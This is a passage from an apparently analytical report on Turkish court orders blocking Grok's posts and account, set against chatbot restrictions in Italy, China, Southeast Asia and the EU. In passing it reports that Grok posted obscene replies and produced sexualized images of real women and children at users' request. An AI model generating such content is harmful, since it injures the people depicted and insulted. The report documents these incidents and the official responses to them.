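The comparison is not quite fair, because the older total covers only Article 8/A. Police, prosecutors and BTK also blocked 6,644 social media accounts in about the first seven months of 2026, according to official figures in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Son 7 ayda 6 bin 644 hesaba erişim engeli* (2026). They linked 3,679 to FETÖ, the government's name for the Gülen movement, which it blames for the 2016 coup attempt. The total includes Instagram, TikTok and Facebook, but X had the most blocks. The autumn increase may therefore have been less sudden than it appears in İFÖD's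 numbers.

The targets varied. Bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor’s X account* (2026) traces the wave to police operations against LGBTI+ groups on 12 September, followed by blocks on people posting about a crisis in investment funds. İFÖD accepts that investigations into illegal betting and obscenity explain part of November's total. Those investigations do not explain the blocks on climate groups that posted about the COP31 summit. They also do not seem to explain why the authorities blocked at least 367 accounts on 30 November. Two days earlier, prosecutors had opened an investigation into allegedly false posts about ten girls and three carers who had been out of contact for hours on a trip. All were found safe.

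On 30 September a judgeship in Bakırköy, a district of Istanbul, ordered a block on EngelliWeb's own account and more than 100 others, on the ground that their posts aimed to disturb public order and could encourage crime. A block on İFÖD's main account followed on 5 October. İFÖD's *Sansür Dalgası Ekim’de de Sürdü* (2026) says that İFÖD has not received the decision on that account and that judges rejected its objections for EngelliWeb, Bianet and İFÖD co-founder Yaman Akdeniz. İFÖD, the main source of data on Turkish blocking, is now also a party to the dispute and has asked the Constitutional Court to use its pilot judgment procedure, which is designed for many cases with the same underlying cause.

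On 12 October a coalition of rights and media freedom groups appealed to both the government and the platforms. *Internet Censorship in Türkiye Must End and Platforms Must Stop Enabling It*, published by the Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project (TLSP), urged X, Meta and others to resist arbitrary orders. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, Human Rights Watch and İFÖD.

X usually complies with blocking orders. Yılmaz reports in *From newspaper seizures to website shutdowns* that it made 90 percent of the accounts targeted in September inaccessible from Türkiye. Its response in November was harder to predict. It withheld the accounts of the journalist Erk Acarer and several environmental groups, but Gıda Dedektifi, a food-safety account with 795,000 followers, was still up when İFÖD checked. Some of these differences may only be delays. X has also contested Turkish orders in court.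 According to İFÖD, it does not forward the decisions to the users whose accounts it withholds, which makes it harder for them to object.

The penalties for noncompliance help explain this. A large foreign network that ignores an Article 8/A order faces a fine of one million lira, which is trivial for X. If the agency's head issued the order, that official can also ban advertising on the platform for up to six months and ask a judge to halve its bandwidth. After another 30 days of refusal, the judge can raise the cut to 90 percent.

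## Whether this was the first state ban on a chatbot's output

On the day of the July order, Yaman Akdeniz wrote on X that "Turkey has become the first country to impose censorship on Grok", Reuters reported. Six months later, Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (2026) described Indonesia as the first country "to deny access to the AI tool". The two claims are compatible because the Ankara court had blocked 50 posts, while Indonesia blocked the whole chatbot. AFP's *Indonesia suspends Musk’s Grok AI over pornographic content* (2026) avoids the apparent conflict by describing Indonesia as the first country to deny "all access".

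Other outlets reported broader or narrower versions of Akdeniz's claim. Global Voices called the July order "a first for an AI chatbot", which covers chatbots worldwide, while Al-Monitor described it only as the first censorship of AI content in Türkiye. Global Voices's version is wrong and Al-Monitor's may be wrong too, but Akdeniz's own claim holds up fairly well.

### Four things a ban can be

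The word "ban" can refer to a block on particular outputs, on the chatbot's account or on the whole service. It can also mean that a government requires the developer to stop the model from answering on some subject. In that case there is no answer to block, and users may mistake the refusal for one of the chatbot's usual refusals.

Blocking individual outputs makes sense only for a chatbot that publishes its answers. ChatGPT mostly replies in private windows, so a court has no public web address to block. X did not let users in general summon Grok in public threads until about March 2025, so few governments had had the chance to block a chatbot's posts before Türkiye did so that July.

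### Earlier restrictions in Italy and China

Italy had restricted two chatbots more than two years earlier. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. At the end of March it issued a similar order to OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

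The Garante's main objections to ChatGPT were that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it and did not check users' ages. It also objected that the chatbot gave false information about people, a complaint about output, but it did not demand the removal of any answer. The Replika case is harder to square with calling Türkiye first, because the Garante's concerns included sexually inappropriate replies to children. Still, the order applied to the processing of data, and no official listed forbidden replies.

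China has gone further than either country. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They forbid chatbots open to the public from generating content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity, among other things. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it and adjust the model to prevent a recurrence.

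A February 2024 technical standard made this a test. Each company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. Without the second set, a company could pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

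China was therefore controlling what chatbots produce almost two years before the Ankara order, so Global Voices' version of the claim is wrong. This doesn't contradict Akdeniz's version, because he named Grok. China, Russia and Iran all block X itself, so people there could not read Grok's posts in July 2025 without getting around a block, but those governments had no need to make a separate decision about Grok. Türkiye was the first country known to have singled it out.

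### The January 2026 blocks and Poland's complaint

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 after users had got it to produce sexualized pictures of real women and children. Two days earlier, xAI had restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Malaysia blocked the chatbot on 11 January, and the Philippines did so the following week. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) and *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) treated the first two countries as joint first because their blocks came so close together.

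Blocking the service suits that problem better than it would have suited the July posts. Anyone could make a new image within seconds, often in private, and the image could harm the person in it without being posted publicly, so blocking a list of web addresses would not have helped. The Ankara court was dealing with public text, most of it apparently from one day, so it could block the posts by listing their addresses.

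Users could reportedly still reach Grok through X during the Southeast Asian blocks, but the blocks gave the three governments bargaining power. All three had restored access by early February, after assurances that X and xAI would restrict the image tools. The governments thus obtained a limit on what the model would produce without any law specifying which requests it had to refuse.

Poland's complaint was much closer to Türkiye's, since it also concerned abuse of politicians in July 2025, but the Polish government took it to the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had received the Polish letter and took the matter "extremely seriously", according to Anadolu Agency's *GROK MERCEK ALTINDA* (2026). He pointed out that X had a duty to assess and reduce the risks that Grok would spread illegal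 content or harm fundamental rights.

The European procedure is slow. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok only in January 2026, after the deepfake scandal, whereas the Turkish judge ruled about a day after the posts appeared. A complaint to Brussels does not itself hide any posts, but it has the advantage of addressing how xAI runs the chatbot, which the company itself identified as the source of the July problems. The Turkish order hid the resulting posts but did not require xAI to do anything to prevent a repeat.

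### Twelve posts about officials

The July order was not the only Turkish decision against individual Grok posts. In August 2026 Expression Interrupted, which monitors press freedom in Türkiye, published an analysis of at least 12 others, all blocked on national security and public order grounds. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) gives the details:

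| Date of block | Grok posts | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | A relative of deputy family minister Zafer Tarıkdaroğlu got a civil service job without the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Stock market manipulation involving deputy culture minister Batuhan Mumcu |
| March 2026 | 3 | Irregularities in an appointment to the pharmacy faculty of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University |
| August 2026 | 2 | Fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of Levent Uysal, an MHP deputy |

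The count evidently leaves out the 50 posts from July. Expression Interrupted may have counted only allegations against officials and institutions, or it may have worked from a different set of decisions. Adding the two figures gives at least 62 blocked posts.

If the first date in the table is right, the July order was not Türkiye's first against Grok, and Al-Monitor and Reuters were wrong to say it was. That mistake would have been easy to make if the four replies were part of a longer list about Tarıkdaroğlu's relative. Akdeniz would still be right about the country, but the first order would have come five months before July.

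The February 2025 date is doubtful, however, because it is earlier than the general launch of tagging on X. The replies would have to come from a trial version, unless the year given for the posts or the order is wrong. İFÖD also begins its account of the 2025 orders against AI tools with the July decision. The other three cases came after July, so the claim that Türkiye had blocked Grok before then depends on this one entry.

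The Istanbul 4th Criminal Judgeship of Peace issued the December order on the 18th. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*, it covered 177 news reports and social media posts about Mumcu, his wife Neslihan and a conglomerate she co-owns. Some of the social media posts were by Oğuz Kaan Salıcı, an opposition member of parliament who had publicly questioned the couple's share dealings. The judge also blocked the website Baba Ocağı and the X account and YouTube channel of the journalist Serdar Akinan.

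These cases have little in common with the obscene replies of July. As far as the reports show, Grok was repeating allegations that politicians and journalists had already made in public. It may have misstated them, and an official who is falsely accused has a legitimate grievance. But deciding whether a minister manipulated shares requires evidence, and the Constitutional Court reserves Article 8/A for content that is plainly unlawful at first sight. The Grok posts about Mumcu are therefore harder to block lawfully than the crudest of the July replies.

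### The orders against Grok and Ask Perplexity

On 11 September 2025, EngelliWeb announced that a court had ordered a block on the entire Grok account. According to İFÖD's annual report, the authorities also ordered a block on Ask Perplexity, the account through which the AI search company Perplexity answers questions on X. İFÖD has not been able to identify the decisions, so the courts and their reasoning remain unknown. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the order on Grok had gone out to internet providers, but the account was still accessible from Türkiye on 12 September. X applied neither order, and Grok's account was still visible in August 2026.

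According to Nazli, Akdeniz wrote that Türkiye had been the first country to block individual Grok posts in July and had now become the first to block the account. More accurately, Türkiye had ordered a block on the account.

Sultanli (2025) noted in *Grok’s X account has been blocked in Turkey* that if X had complied, users in Türkiye could still have typed "@grok" under a post but would not have seen the reply. They would still have had the private chatbot, but not the public answers that everyone reading an argument can see.

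Blocking Grok's whole account would have removed months of answers about football scores and recipes. Korkut's *From exception to rule* describes such blocks as both erasing past posts and banning future ones. Korkut writes about journalists, but the description fits Grok at least as well, because no judge can assess answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

Korkut also cites two judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights criticised Türkiye for blocking far more than the offending content. In *Ahmet Yıldırım* (2012) the block covered all of Google Sites, and in *Cengiz and Others* (2015) it covered YouTube. Both disputes began with alleged insults to Atatürk. Blocking a single account restricts much less than blocking YouTube, and the authorities could argue that listing individual posts is futile because Grok can write new ones on request, but they would still have to explain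 why they couldn't block less than the whole account.

Ask Perplexity had no comparable scandal in Türkiye, so the events of July do not easily explain its inclusion. Its inclusion suggests that the authorities objected to any chatbot answering in public, but this is a guess without the text of the decisions. X's refusal is also unexplained. Grok belongs to the same group of companies, which gave X a commercial reason to protect it, but X also left a competitor's account online. No penalty against X for ignoring the two orders has become public.

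### From blocked posts to blocked answers

Stockholm Center for Freedom reported comments from two experts on the 12 blocked posts. The lawyer Faruk Çayır argued that chatbot answers have become part of how public information circulates, because the systems compile what is already online, so attempts to keep them from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. The media scholar Ceren Sözeri worried about the public's ability to get information about officials and hold them to account. Her objection applies to the posts that judges have already blocked, but Türkiye has not been seen to keep a chatbot from answering on a subject, which was Çayır's concern.

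The blocked posts alone are weak evidence that this step is coming. Twelve posts in about 18 months is few compared with the 1,592 X posts that judges blocked under Article 8/A in 2025. In the Mumcu case, the Grok replies were a few items in a long order about one man, and whoever compiled the list had probably just searched for his name. None of the four decisions is reported to have required xAI to change the model. The order against the whole account supports Çayır better, because it would have hidden answers in advance, whatever their subject.

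His warning is also more convincing because blocking a post achieves little. It doesn't change the model, so Grok can give another user the same answer the next day at a new address, and the official then needs a new order. An İzmir judgeship had already blocked material about the Mumcu allegations in April 2025, but by December the allegations were circulating again, including in Grok's replies. Officials who want to stop such answers therefore have an obvious reason to ask for something stronger than another list of posts to block.

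That need not involve a court order about the model. Judges using Article 8/A can also order websites to delete content. A chatbot running abroad can still draw on a post that X withholds in Türkiye, but it may lose a source if a news site deletes a report. The government could also pressure the company directly, as the Southeast Asian governments did in January 2026. Transport minister Uraloğlu did this in July 2025 when he threatened to ban Grok, and then X, although he was asking for an end to the swearing, not for silence about officials.

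xAI could give way to such pressure without announcing it. It already had some means of screening Grok's answers before publication, since it said in July 2025 that it was doing so for hate speech. When Global Voices asked Grok about the court order, the chatbot replied that it was still available to Turkish users, "just with a bit more caution". That is no evidence of a change, because a chatbot's description of itself is generated text like any other and xAI confirmed nothing of the kind.

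A better test would be to ask Grok the same questions about Mumcu or the pharmacy faculty in Turkish, from inside and outside Türkiye, and to repeat them over several months. A refusal would still be ambiguous, because a well-run chatbot should be careful with unproven accusations against named people. A refusal that appeared only in Türkiye, or only after an order, would be more suspicious.

No Turkish order requiring Grok to refuse a subject has been reported, and neither has any new order against its posts or account since August 2026. This lack of reports is weaker evidence that no such orders exist than it would have been a year earlier, because the press learned of the September 2025 order from EngelliWeb, and a judge ordered EngelliWeb's own X account blocked a year later. EngelliWeb would in any case have trouble detecting a private instruction to xAI, because it records blocked web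 addresses and an answer that Grok never gave has no address.
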